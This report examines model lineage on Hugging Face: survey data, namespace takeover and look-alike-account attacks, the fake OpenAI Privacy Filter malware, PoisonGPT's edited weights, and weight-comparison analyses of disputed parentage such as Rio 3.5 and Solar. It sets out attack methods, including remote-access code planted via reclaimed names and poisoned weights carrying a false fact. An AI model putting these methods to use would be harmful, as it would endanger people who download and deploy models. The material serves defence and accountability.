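Censuses show which fields are blank, but not why, or what users do about it. The best source on those questions is Ajibode and colleagues' survey of 50 publishers and 95 users. In April and May 2026, they invited 697 publishers and 1,838 users who had public email addresses on GitHub, choosing some at random and others for their recent activity. The survey therefore leaves out people who can't be reached this way, and its findings may not apply to companies with private registries.

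Sixty percent of publishers and 40% of users used the hub's tags and model cards to check a model's base. Many also consulted academic papers or relied on the developer's reputation. Only 24% of publishers and 15% of users audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. Respondents also used platform tools and version histories to trace lineage further back, and users in particular compared several sources. About one in seven in each group had used a dedicated lineage tool.

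The most common obstacles were:

| Obstacle | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered over GitHub, Hugging Face and papers | 54% | 42% |
| Base model not documented | 40% | 45% |
| Several overlapping adaptations | 36% | 24% |
| Derived models not clearly linked to their parents | 36% | 22% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34% | 27% |
| Inconsistent names | 26% | 23% |

When respondents suspected a flaw in a parent model, they were more likely to test their own model's behaviour than to trace its ancestry. Testing can reveal a visible bias, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

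Almost two thirds of the publishers surveyed said that time pressure always or often kept them from documenting their models fully. About 40% said the same of technical complexity, and only about 10% said it of a need to keep the base model secret. These answers suggest that many fields are left blank because publishers are in a hurry, although a publisher who wanted to hide a model's origin might not admit it in a survey.

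Ajibode and colleagues also conclude that publishers and users disagree about where information belongs. For example, 65% of publishers put test results in the README, while 38% of users expected them in the model card. On Hugging Face the README and the model card are the same file, so part of the disagreement may come from the survey's wording.

### What it would cost to fill the gaps

The most direct remedy would be to make publishers name a model's parent before uploading it, but Horwitz and colleagues think compulsory documentation is "doomed to fail". They compare it to code documentation, which few people write even though everyone recommends it, and note that a new rule wouldn't help with the millions of models already online.

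The comparison is fair for a complete model card but less fair for a single question about the parent model. If answering that question took a minute, publishers would have spent about 19,000 hours on the 1.1 million repositories they created in 2025. Full cards, at half an hour each, would have taken more than 570,000 hours. Much of this work would fall on hobbyists, who may upload dozens of experiments that hardly anyone downloads.

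The question would need "none" and "unknown" as answers. Otherwise, someone who had trained a model from scratch or fine-tuned an unlabelled file would have to invent a parent. People could still lie, and everyone who uploads models with a script would have to update the script.

Users in the survey were more enthusiastic than publishers about such rules. They favored measures including a compulsory card template and a duty to disclose parent models, while publishers preferred naming and versioning standards and a visual lineage graph. Both groups, including 60% of publishers, expected strong resistance to making SPDX's AI profile compulsory.

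Having software fill in the field would take less work. A program that fine-tunes or quantizes a model has to load the parent first, so it often has the parent's name and could write it into the new card. Only the few teams that maintain these programs would have to do the work. This wouldn't help if the user had loaded the parent from a folder called `model_final`, and anyone could delete the entry before uploading.

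Hubs could also check uploads automatically, most simply by confirming that the named parent exists and was uploaded before the child. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented pairs, so an exception would be worth reviewing. This check would catch some mistakes, but not a false claim that names a plausible parent.

Comparing weights would catch more. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a seven-billion-weight model and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. Scanning the roughly 3,100 new repositories added each day in 2025 would take about 105 hours of computer time a day, which five such computers could handle. But the tool compares each model with only 37 base models, so at best it could link Larch-Blend-7B to Larch-7B, not to the two fine-tunes that went into it.

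Mistakes would probably be a bigger problem for a hub than computing time. If the scan wrongly linked one upload in a thousand to someone else's model, the hub would have made over 1,100 false accusations in 2025. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make. They report none in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of one or two per cent. A hub could reduce the harm by privately asking the uploader whether the detected model is the parent, instead of publishing the result, though someone would still have to deal with uploaders who disagree.

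Community members can already propose corrections to a model's metadata, and Hugging Face has run a volunteer campaign to add missing metadata. The results depend on the model's owner, as three proposals from Hugging Face employees show. In *Add base_model metadata*, davanstrien proposed filling in the `base_model` field for one model, and the owner accepted the change. julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, suggested the same to a publisher of quantized models, who added the field by hand and promised to include it from then on. A similar proposal by nielsr, in *Add metadata and improve model card*, was still waiting for the owner in July 2026.

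Wei and colleagues found no parent for about 1.8 million models. Volunteers couldn't check them all, since five minutes on each would take 150,000 hours, but they could achieve much more by starting with models that have many descendants. Horwitz and colleagues did something similar for their atlas. They went through the 800 largest groups of connected models by hand and filled in missing parents, which joined some of the large groups together.

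## Cases in which a model's name was borrowed or taken over

Model cards, purls and download scripts nearly all refer to a model by its owner's account name. Anyone who gains control of that name, or registers one that looks like it, can therefore pass off other files as the model.

### Names that their owners gave up

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, showed how a stranger can take over an abandoned name. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. A stranger can register it and create a repository with the same name as one of the old ones. A script that downloads the model by owner and name will then get the stranger's files.

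Suppose Fernhill deletes its account. Requests for `Fernhill/Larch-7B` fail with a "not found" error, so users notice that something has changed. Now suppose instead that another company, Northmoor, buys Fernhill, moves the model to `Northmoor/Larch-7B` and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing scripts keep working and users get no warning. If a stranger then registers `Fernhill` and uploads a model called `Larch-7B`, the redirect stops and the same scripts fetch the stranger's model. Model cards that list `Fernhill/Larch-7B` as a parent would also refer to the wrong repository.

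Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, a green check mark means Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Several models with this mark belonged to Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the vacant names, uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code ran and let them into the container that hosted the model. The container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

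The researchers used the same method on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry to gain initial access to the user's Azure environment. In both tests the model came from the cloud company's own catalogue, so a real customer might have deployed it without ever visiting Hugging Face. Google's Kaggle also listed several models with vacant owner names, but the researchers describe no test there.

They then searched GitHub for code that downloads models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether each owner's account still existed. Thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, referred to names that a stranger could register. The researchers give no exact figure and report no real attack using this method.

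They had told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This should catch most abandoned names, but it might miss one that a stranger registered within hours of its deletion, because the account would no longer be missing. Microsoft and Hugging Face also knew about the problem. Saraf and Balassiano describe no fix by either company, and SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions only Google's.

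Hugging Face has a related problem with Spaces, the apps that people host on its site. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Space is My Zone* that Hugging Face forms an app's web address by replacing the slash after the owner's name with a hyphen. Since account names may also contain hyphens, `fernhill/larch-chat` and `fernhill-larch/chat` would have the same address. An attacker could use such a clash to put code into other websites that embed the app.

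### Whether Hugging Face reserves old names

Hugging Face reserves some old names, but it doesn't seem to have published a rule about which ones. The security company Legit Security reported the redirect problem to Hugging Face in 2023. It had registered the name `sberbank-ai`, which an account had given up when it renamed itself `ai-forever`. The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Legit Security found tens of other accounts with the same weakness by comparing archived copies of the hub's pages with the current site.

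Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular names. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, it automatically retired the old names of the most popular models, and staff had to retire the rest by hand. The mechanism had missed `sberbank-ai`, which Hugging Face added to its blocklist only after the report.

Two years later, Saraf and Balassiano could still register deleted names that Google and Microsoft listed in their catalogues. In a forum thread from summer 2026, *How to change your username*, a user who didn't work for Hugging Face found nothing in its public documentation on whether an organisation's old name stays attached to it after a rename, or for how long. Owners are therefore safer assuming that a stranger can register any name they give up. The simplest precaution is to keep the old account open and empty after moving the models.

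### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as `openai/privacy-filter`. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in another repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake repository copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program from the repository. On Windows computers, this program installed password-stealing software.

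HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, which normally means registering a likely misspelling of a known name, but "Open-OSS" is hardly a misspelling of "openai". People probably recognised the model's name, which the attacker had copied exactly, and the familiar text on the page.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* restated the download count as "more than 240,000 computers". HiddenLayer's report doesn't support that, because it describes both the download and like counts as "almost certainly artificially inflated". HiddenLayer had already questioned the download count in the version it published on the first day.

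The evidence of manipulation is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. Real users are very unlikely to have chosen such similar names so consistently, although a name of this kind doesn't prove that an individual account is fake.

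Downloads are even easier to inflate. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the hub counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file, including requests for information about the file that transfer none of its contents. Hugging Face also says it doesn't remove repeated downloads by the same user. A count of 244,000 in 18 hours is just under four requests a second, which a single computer could easily send.

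Even a genuine download caused no infection unless the person also ran the program on Windows. The number of victims is therefore unknown and could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands. The download count does little to narrow that range. Hugging Face's request logs could give a better estimate, since they would show how many requests came from the same source.

HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled access. Neither source mentions a wider change to the trending list or to the rules for new accounts.

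Some of the accounts that had liked the fake also followed a user called `anthfu`, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious code two weeks earlier, under names such as `anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro` and `anthfu/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF`. These names are harder to police because hobbyists routinely upload legitimate conversions of well-known models under their own accounts and keep the original model's name. Someone looking for a GGUF version of a Qwen model expects to find it under an unfamiliar account.

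### Look-alike organisations

The best-known demonstration of a look-alike name is PoisonGPT. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Its other answers stayed almost the same. Mithril uploaded the edited model under the account name `EleuterAI`, without the "h", and then revealed what it had done. Hugging Face later disabled the repository. Unlike the fake Privacy Filter, PoisonGPT carried the harm in its weights, so a scan for malicious programs would have found nothing.

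Attackers have also used look-alike names. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes accounts that imitated Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other companies. The security company found them while checking over 500,000 models, and several of the accounts contained malicious code. One account, `facebook-llama`, was easy to mistake for Meta's official `meta-llama` because Meta used to be called Facebook.

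Hugging Face gives organisations a badge if they prove that they control a web domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations, or about 3%, were verified, so a missing badge was hardly a warning sign. Protect AI adds that people easily overlook a missing badge on the website, and that a program downloading a model cannot check for one.

An account with a project's exact name may belong to someone else. In May 2025 members of Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, noticed that somebody had registered `debian` on Hugging Face. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, reports contacting Hugging Face and setting up a temporary organisation, `DebianOrg`. Hugging Face lets people join an organisation automatically if their email address matches its domain. Kastner couldn't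 join `debian` this way and concluded that it had no link to debian.org. There is no sign that whoever registered the name meant any harm, but users could have mistaken the account for Debian's own.

### Which safeguards would have worked

Pinning a commit, checking a signature and reserving names protect against different attacks:

| What happened | Pinned commit | Signature from a known publisher | Reserved names |
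|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger registers an abandoned name | Works; the download fails | Works if the software requires it | Works if the hub never releases the name |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Doesn't help | Works if the software requires OpenAI's signature | Doesn't help; OpenAI already had `openai` |
| `facebook-llama` | Doesn't help | Works if the software requires Meta's signature | Works only if the hub also reserves variants |
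| PoisonGPT | Doesn't help | Works if the software requires EleutherAI's signature | Works only if the hub also blocks misspellings |

Pinning works against a takeover because the stranger's repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. Legit Security notes that Hugging Face recommends pinning for this reason. The user must have pinned a commit, not a branch or tag, while the real owner still had the account. Because a failed download is still an interruption, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a checked copy of important models in storage that the user controls.

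A person who finds a fake through a search or the trending list has no earlier commit to compare it with, so pinning a commit would keep them on the fake.

Requiring a signature covers more cases, but only for models whose publishers sign them. The software must also reject unsigned files, since an impostor can leave the signature out. Abandoned names are also a problem if the signer is identified by an email address. A company that closes may give up its web domain along with its Hugging Face account, and whoever buys the domain could then receive the company's email and perhaps sign in its name.

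One advantage of signatures is that they don't depend on the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an intruder had broken into part of the company's production systems. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the intruder had replaced any, the account names would still have looked right, but a signature check using the publisher's key, obtained independently of the hub, would have failed.

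Permanently reserving every deleted name would stop takeovers without any effort by users, which matters because developers of thousands of open-source projects are unlikely to update their code soon. However, newcomers could never use those names. A narrower rule would let someone register `Fernhill` again but not create a repository called `Larch-7B` there, so old scripts would fail instead of fetching the wrong model.

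Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes a June change that lets publishers upload models from an automated build system without storing a secret access token. This makes it harder to steal a publisher's credentials but doesn't affect strangers who use their own accounts.

A company can guard against look-alike accounts by allowing downloads only from accounts on a vetted list. Such a list would have blocked `Open-OSS`, `facebook-llama` and `EleuterAI`. It would not block a stranger who had taken over a listed account, so the company would also need to pin commits.

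### How common impersonation is

These cases show that impersonation is possible and that people have attempted it, but not how often it happens. Protect AI, for example, says how many models it was checking but not how many look-alike accounts it found. Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products and have reason to publicise striking finds.

The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes "mass substitution" on Hugging Face. In one case, people who wanted to run Qwen2 ended up mining cryptocurrency for someone else. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

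A much larger scan suggests that malicious models are rare. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, examined all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, or fewer than one in 600,000. They had 2,428 downloads between them, which Düzgün wrongly calls victims in the title. But Düzgün was looking for malware, so the scan would not have counted a model like PoisonGPT.

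Scans also miss fakes that the hub has already removed. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November 2026 campaign that included a fake Llama model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and the researchers who found them saw no sign of a real victim. An AI agent had built the fake model, so mass-producing fakes may soon take very little effort.

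Takeovers are the hardest to count. Horwitz and colleagues' 1,612 missing parent models show that repositories often disappear, but many of their owners may have kept their accounts, in which case nobody else can register the names. To find past takeovers, an outsider would have to know who held each name at different times. Legit Security had to piece together old names from web archives, which had saved only some of the hub's pages. Hugging Face could presumably count takeovers from its account records.

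## Cases in which a model's parentage was hidden, misstated or wrongly disputed

Disputes over parentage usually involve a developer accused of putting its own name on a model built from someone else's weights, whereas impersonators put a well-known name on their own files. Open licences generally allow people to build on a model, so these disputes are mostly about whether the developer disclosed the parent. Outsiders have to work out the parentage from the weights, the model's answers, network traffic or whatever records the developer agrees to show.

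### Rio 3.5

In June 2026 IplanRio, the IT company of the city of Rio de Janeiro, published a language model with 397 billion weights. The original model card, preserved in a copy titled *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, describes the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", meaning that IplanRio had taken Alibaba's finished model and trained it further.

On 14 June Nex-AGI, a lab at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, published a different account on GitHub. *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge of an existing model* (2026) reproduces the opening of its post. Nex-AGI wrote that Rio's weights were an average of Qwen and its own model, Nex-N2-Pro, with about 60% from Nex. It also wrote that it had found no evidence that IplanRio had done any training. Rio's model card had not mentioned Nex.

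The post also accused IplanRio of presenting Rio as an original model, which was too broad. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) traces the model card's history and finds Qwen in the `base_model` field from the second version onwards. Qwen was also an ancestor through Nex-N2-Pro, which Nex-AGI had built on the same Qwen model, according to the model card *Nex-N2-Pro*. IplanRio's declared lineage was correct but incomplete, because it omitted Nex-N2-Pro, which had contributed more than Qwen by Nex-AGI's analysis.

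#### The weight test

Nex-AGI's main evidence rests on simple algebra. If someone makes Rio by averaging the two models, every weight satisfies

Rio = α·Nex + (1 − α)·Qwen

where α is Nex's share. Subtracting Qwen from both sides gives

Rio − Qwen = α(Nex − Qwen)

Rio's weights must then differ from Qwen's in the same direction as Nex's do, and by a fixed fraction of the amount. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in Qwen and 0.60 in Nex, and another is 0.20 in Qwen and 0.16 in Nex. With α = 0.57, Rio's values are 0.557 and 0.1772. They differ from Qwen's by 0.057 and −0.0228, each 57% of Nex's difference. A single weight can fit some value of α by chance, but millions of weights are very unlikely to share one unless somebody averaged the models.

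For each tensor, Nex-AGI calculated α and a cosine, which measures how closely two lists of numbers x and y point in the same direction:

cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated and scattered around zero. Here x is Rio − Qwen and y is Nex − Qwen. AkitaOnRails gives these results:

| Part of the model | α | Cosine |
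|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | 0.586 | 0.984 |

Routed experts are blocks of weights, and the model uses only a few of these blocks for each token. They hold 387 billion of the model's 397 billion weights, so their result matters most.

Subtracting Qwen is essential because two models that both started from it would look very similar in a direct comparison, even if their developers had worked independently. The subtraction leaves only what changed afterwards.

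The Context's *Rio's sovereign LLM falls apart* (2026) gives the cosine expected by chance as about ±0.0001. Two unrelated lists of n numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, so this figure corresponds to a tensor with 100 million weights. For a tensor of that size, a cosine of 0.99 is nearly 10,000 standard deviations from chance.

That comparison overstates the strength of the evidence because it is based on the assumption that unrelated fine-tunes change a model in completely unrelated directions. Two teams that train Qwen on similar programming tasks might change some weights in the same direction. Other fine-tunes of Qwen are a fairer comparison, and Nex-AGI reports that those could not be explained as averages of this kind.

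The result leaves a little room for other processing. At a cosine of 0.993, the part of Rio's difference from Qwen that Nex doesn't account for is about 12% as large as the part it does, and at 0.984 it is about 18%. Rounding could explain this remainder. If IplanRio stored the merged weights in bfloat16, rounding would have changed each one by up to 0.4%, which would produce a remainder of roughly this size if Nex-AGI's training had changed Qwen's weights by around 2%. But the remainder could also hide a small amount of training by IplanRio, so the result shows no evidence of such training but doesn't rule it out.

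The value of α also varies between parts of the model by more than the ±0.0016 that Nex-AGI reports for the experts. Either the recipe differed slightly between parts, or rounding shifted some of the estimates. The widely repeated 60/40 split approximates the measured shares, which are closer to 57–59% Nex.

#### The identity questions

Nex-AGI also removed Rio's built-in instruction, which began "You are Rio", and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. Of the answers, 95 identified the model as Nex, 88 named Nex-AGI as its maker, and none identified it as Rio. The model also reproduced a description of Nex-AGI's organisation that the lab had trained into its own model.

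This is weaker evidence than the weights. AkitaOnRails points out that a model can give another model's name because of its training data. If IplanRio had trained Qwen on text written by Nex, Rio might have learned to say "I am Nex" without inheriting any of Nex's weights. The two tests are more useful together, because each possible history of Rio predicts a different combination of results:

| How IplanRio might have made Rio | Name the model gives | Cosine | α |
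|---|---|---|---|
| Training Qwen on unrelated data | Not Nex | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Training Qwen on Nex's answers | Possibly Nex | Well below 1 | Not constant |
| Training Nex a little further | Probably Nex | High | Near 1 |
| Averaging Nex and Qwen | Often Nex | Near 1 | Nearly constant, below 1 |

Only averaging fits both the answers and the weights.

#### The explanation of a mistaken upload

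IplanRio changed the model card about an hour after the accusation, according to AkitaOnRails, and removed the weight files. The new card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, describes the model as a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen, followed by on-policy distillation from a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates answers and is trained using the teacher model's evaluations of them. IplanRio apologised, wrote that it had uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of the finished one, and promised to upload the correct model as soon as possible.

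IplanRio gave the press the same explanation. In a statement quoted in Gonçalves (2026), *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, it confirmed the merge, defended it as a cheap and legitimate way to build on open models, and blamed an operational error for the publication of test files.

Rio's mayor described the model as trained in the city with public funding over the previous year, but a member of the team wrote that they had spent no public money and had obtained computing credits in exchange for old training code. Neither statement affects the weight test, but the mayor's would lead people to expect much more training than anyone has found in the published files.

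The Context goes further and treats the 40% of Qwen as a sign of intent. It argues that Nex-N2-Pro was the better model, so the only reason to dilute it was to make the result look different. AkitaOnRails' programming test supports the claim that Nex was better, with 83 points out of 100 for Nex and 42 for Qwen, but the test was a single task and didn't include Rio. Developers also merge a fine-tuned model with its base for ordinary reasons, such as recovering abilities that fine-tuning damaged. tarruda, who published a quantized copy of Rio, reports in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B-GGUF* that the model seems to use less reasoning than Nex for similar results and doesn't get stuck in reasoning loops. This is only one user's impression, but it is enough to show that dilution can have another purpose.

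On 20 June, six days after the accusation, IplanRio was still promising the correct model on the model card. Uploading it later would show that IplanRio could produce a distilled version, but not that this version had existed on 14 June, since the team could have trained it in the meantime. Dated training logs would be better evidence, and a signature of the finished weights, recorded in a public log before the dispute, would be stronger still.

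Anyone who saved the withdrawn files could also partly check IplanRio's explanation by running them on the benchmarks in the original model card. If the files reproduced the published scores, that would mean IplanRio had measured the merged model, making it harder to believe that a different model was ready for release. Clearly lower scores would give the explanation some support.

The weight test also needs independent replication, because Nex-AGI has an interest in the result and neither AkitaOnRails nor tarruda repeated the test. Each model takes up about 800 GB at two bytes per weight, but a sceptic could compare just a few tensors. Replication is less urgent now that IplanRio has confirmed that the published files were a merge of these two models, although its confirmation did not cover the exact shares.

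#### Copies that kept the old description

Copies of a model card don't change when the original is corrected. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B* still has the original description. The text for tarruda's copy credits both parents, but the model tree on the same page lists only Qwen, so a search of the tree for descendants of Nex-N2-Pro would miss it.

tarruda also replaced Rio's chat template with Qwen's because it contained misleading information about the model's training. People who use this version with its default template will therefore not get the instruction that made the model call itself Rio.

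The licence label had a similar problem, because IplanRio had labelled Rio MIT while both parents use Apache 2.0. AkitaOnRails explains that Apache 2.0 lets people publish altered versions under other terms if they pass on the original licence and notices. tarruda labelled the quantized copy Apache 2.0 to match the parents.

### Solar Open 100B and the LayerNorm cosine

Upstage, a South Korean company, released Solar Open 100B as a model trained from scratch. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, wrongly claimed that it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights.

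LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers inside a network at a manageable size. Its weights are multipliers, one for each feature. Developers usually start them all at 1, and training then adjusts each one. In many models most of them remain positive and fairly close to a common value, so the cosine similarity between two models' LayerNorm weights can be high even if the models are unrelated.

Take two invented models with four multipliers each:

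- model A: 1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8
- model B: 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8

The pattern of high and low values in A is uncorrelated with the pattern in B. Yet the sum of the products is 4.00 and the sum of squares for each model is 4.16, so the cosine is 4.00/4.16, or 0.96. It is this high almost entirely because both lists are centred on 1.

The same calculation works for long lists. Suppose the multipliers in both models have mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and vary independently. The average product of two matching entries is 1, and the average square is 1 + σ², which gives

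cosine = 1/(1 + σ²)

With σ = 0.182 this is 0.968, the figure in the accusation. Two unrelated models can therefore reach 96.8% if their multipliers typically vary by about 18% around the average. As the list of multipliers gets longer, the cosine settles at 0.968 instead of falling towards zero.

Subtracting each list's mean before calculating the cosine corrects this and gives the ordinary correlation coefficient. For the two invented models, the lists become 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2. The products cancel, so the correlation is exactly zero. For long independent lists, it would be close to zero.

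Rio's cosines of 0.984 to 0.993 and Solar's 0.968 measure different things. Nex-AGI calculated Rio's after subtracting the shared ancestor's weights from the models. Solar's came from comparing LayerNorm weights without subtracting their shared starting value of 1, so it mostly reflects a convention that many developers follow.

If the accuser had also compared Solar with several models that nobody suspected of being related to it, this control would have shown, without any algebra, that similarly high cosines were common and 96.8% was unremarkable. LayerNorm weights were also a poor choice for the comparison because they are a tiny fraction of a model, and a developer who had really copied GLM-4.5-Air would have left traces in the far larger attention and expert matrices.

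Upstage responded within days with a public verification session, where it showed training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Such records help show whether a model was trained from random weights, because its error would then start at a predictable level. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens its average error, which training programs normally report as a natural logarithm, starts at about ln(200,000) = 12.2. A model that starts from someone else's trained weights begins far lower, unless its developer has changed the tokenizer or otherwise damaged the weights.

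A developer could fake a log, which is only a list of numbers. Faking a series of checkpoints would be much harder, because the weights would have to move gradually from random values to the published model, and each checkpoint would have to match the performance recorded in the log. The head of Sionic AI apologised for publishing the accusation without a more rigorous check.

The episode supports Cisco's view that a false link does immediate harm. Upstage was competing in a government programme for domestically developed models, so a finding that it had copied a Chinese model could have done far more than embarrass it. The company cleared itself quickly because it had kept its records and was willing to show them. A smaller team that had deleted its early checkpoints to save space would have had only the statistical argument, which is correct but takes longer to explain than the claim that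 two models are "96.8% similar".

### Composer 2 and Quasar 438B

Outsiders can't run a weight test on a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. In March 2026, Cursor, a US company that makes an AI code editor, released such a model, Composer 2, without naming the model it was based on. A user who examined the traffic between the editor and Cursor's servers found a model ID containing `kimi-k2p5-rl`. The ID seemed to refer to Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers.

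An ID like this is a label that somebody typed, so it could not prove descent on its own. An engineer could have kept it from an earlier experiment or assigned it to a model used only for comparison. But the ID was specific, and Cursor had no obvious reason to invent it. The company then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged that it should have said so in the announcement.

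Some then suspected that Cursor had breached the licence, which requires large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5". Moonshot settled this by saying that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. A company can agree on separate terms with a model's owner, so a missing name in the interface doesn't by itself show a breach. Users could not have known about the arrangement before Moonshot mentioned it.

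Cursor said in its defence that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2, and its own training for the rest. This doesn't mean that a quarter of Composer 2's weights came from Kimi, because Cursor began with Kimi's complete set of weights and changed them through training. The 57% in the Rio case, however, does describe the weights themselves, since each one is a weighted average of two values.

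If the figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base model. Extra training on that scale can change a model's abilities considerably, and it supports Cursor's claim that it did substantial work of its own. It doesn't change the lineage under Cisco's definition, which depends on the model the training started from.

The European Commission's guidelines on modified models use the same ratio and set the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of the original compute. If Cursor counts compute as the Commission does, three times the original would be nine times the threshold, and Composer 2 would be an unusual case of a derived model whose developer counts as a provider.

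Outsiders can't check the figure because Cursor publishes neither the model's weights nor its training records. They can't check the parentage directly either. The evidence for it is a name in network traffic and the agreement of two companies that know the facts. That is good evidence, but it depends on the companies' willingness to talk. If Cursor had given the model a neutral ID, the question of parentage might not have come up.

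In the September 2026 dispute over Quasar 438B, the company behind the model had already disclosed its parent. The company's page of 3 September named GLM-5.2, a later model in the same Zhipu family as GLM-4.5-Air. The dispute was about how later publicity presented the model. Readers can reasonably object to an announcement that leaves out the parent, since far more people see announcements than technical pages, but this is a lesser fault than a false record. Anyone who traced Quasar through the company's page would have found the right family.

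A page that names the parent model supports the developer only if it did so before the complaint, not if the name was added even an hour later. Outsiders could check this for Rio because its repository had a public commit history, which showed what IplanRio had written at each point. Company websites usually have no such history, so readers depend on a web archive having saved the page in time.

### Pangu Pro MoE

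The dispute over the origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is unresolved. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the attention weights in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements. Huawei denied the claim, saying that it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips and had not built it on another company's model. It said that it had used some open-source code in accordance with the licences.

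A correlation coefficient already subtracts the mean, so the mistake in the Solar case doesn't apply here, but the correlation can still be high for unrelated models. If the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in many models, two unrelated profiles will share that trend. For example, the profiles 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 simply because both rise. How strongly a correlation of 0.927 supports shared parentage depends on how often independently trained models score as high, and a few comparisons with other models can't establish that.

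Nex-AGI's more direct method couldn't be used here because it needs three models whose tensors have the same shapes, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model with several times as many weights as Qwen2.5-14B, which has no experts. Someone could in principle build such a model from a smaller one by copying and rearranging its parts, but outsiders would have to guess how this was done before they could match the weights, and long training after the copying would make the original weights harder to recognize.

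The remaining evidence had to come from records and witnesses. An anonymous author who claimed to belong to the Pangu team published an account of copying inside the company, but readers couldn't confirm who had written it. Huawei denied the copying and, unlike Upstage, didn't hold a public review of its training records. Early checkpoints could have confirmed or refuted the allegation. Without them, the 0.927 correlation justifies further investigation but is too little to support a conclusion.

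Cisco labels ambiguous pairs "independent" by default, so it would give this pair the same label as the pair of Solar and GLM-4.5-Air, although only Upstage, Solar's developer, has produced strong evidence of independence.

### Llama3-V and Reflection 70B

In 2024, a small team with ties to Stanford University presented Llama3-V, a model for text and images, as its own inexpensive work. Users noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, with some names changed. MiniCPM's developers added stronger evidence. Llama3-V could read characters on ancient bamboo strips, which their own model had learned to do from scans they had not published. Members of the Llama3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

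An unusual ability of this kind is better evidence of copying than a similar benchmark score, because another team could hardly have developed it independently. Like Rio's recitation of Nex-AGI's description of itself, however, it doesn't prove that weights were copied, since a model could also acquire it by training on the other model's answers. The matching structure and code made copying the simpler explanation.

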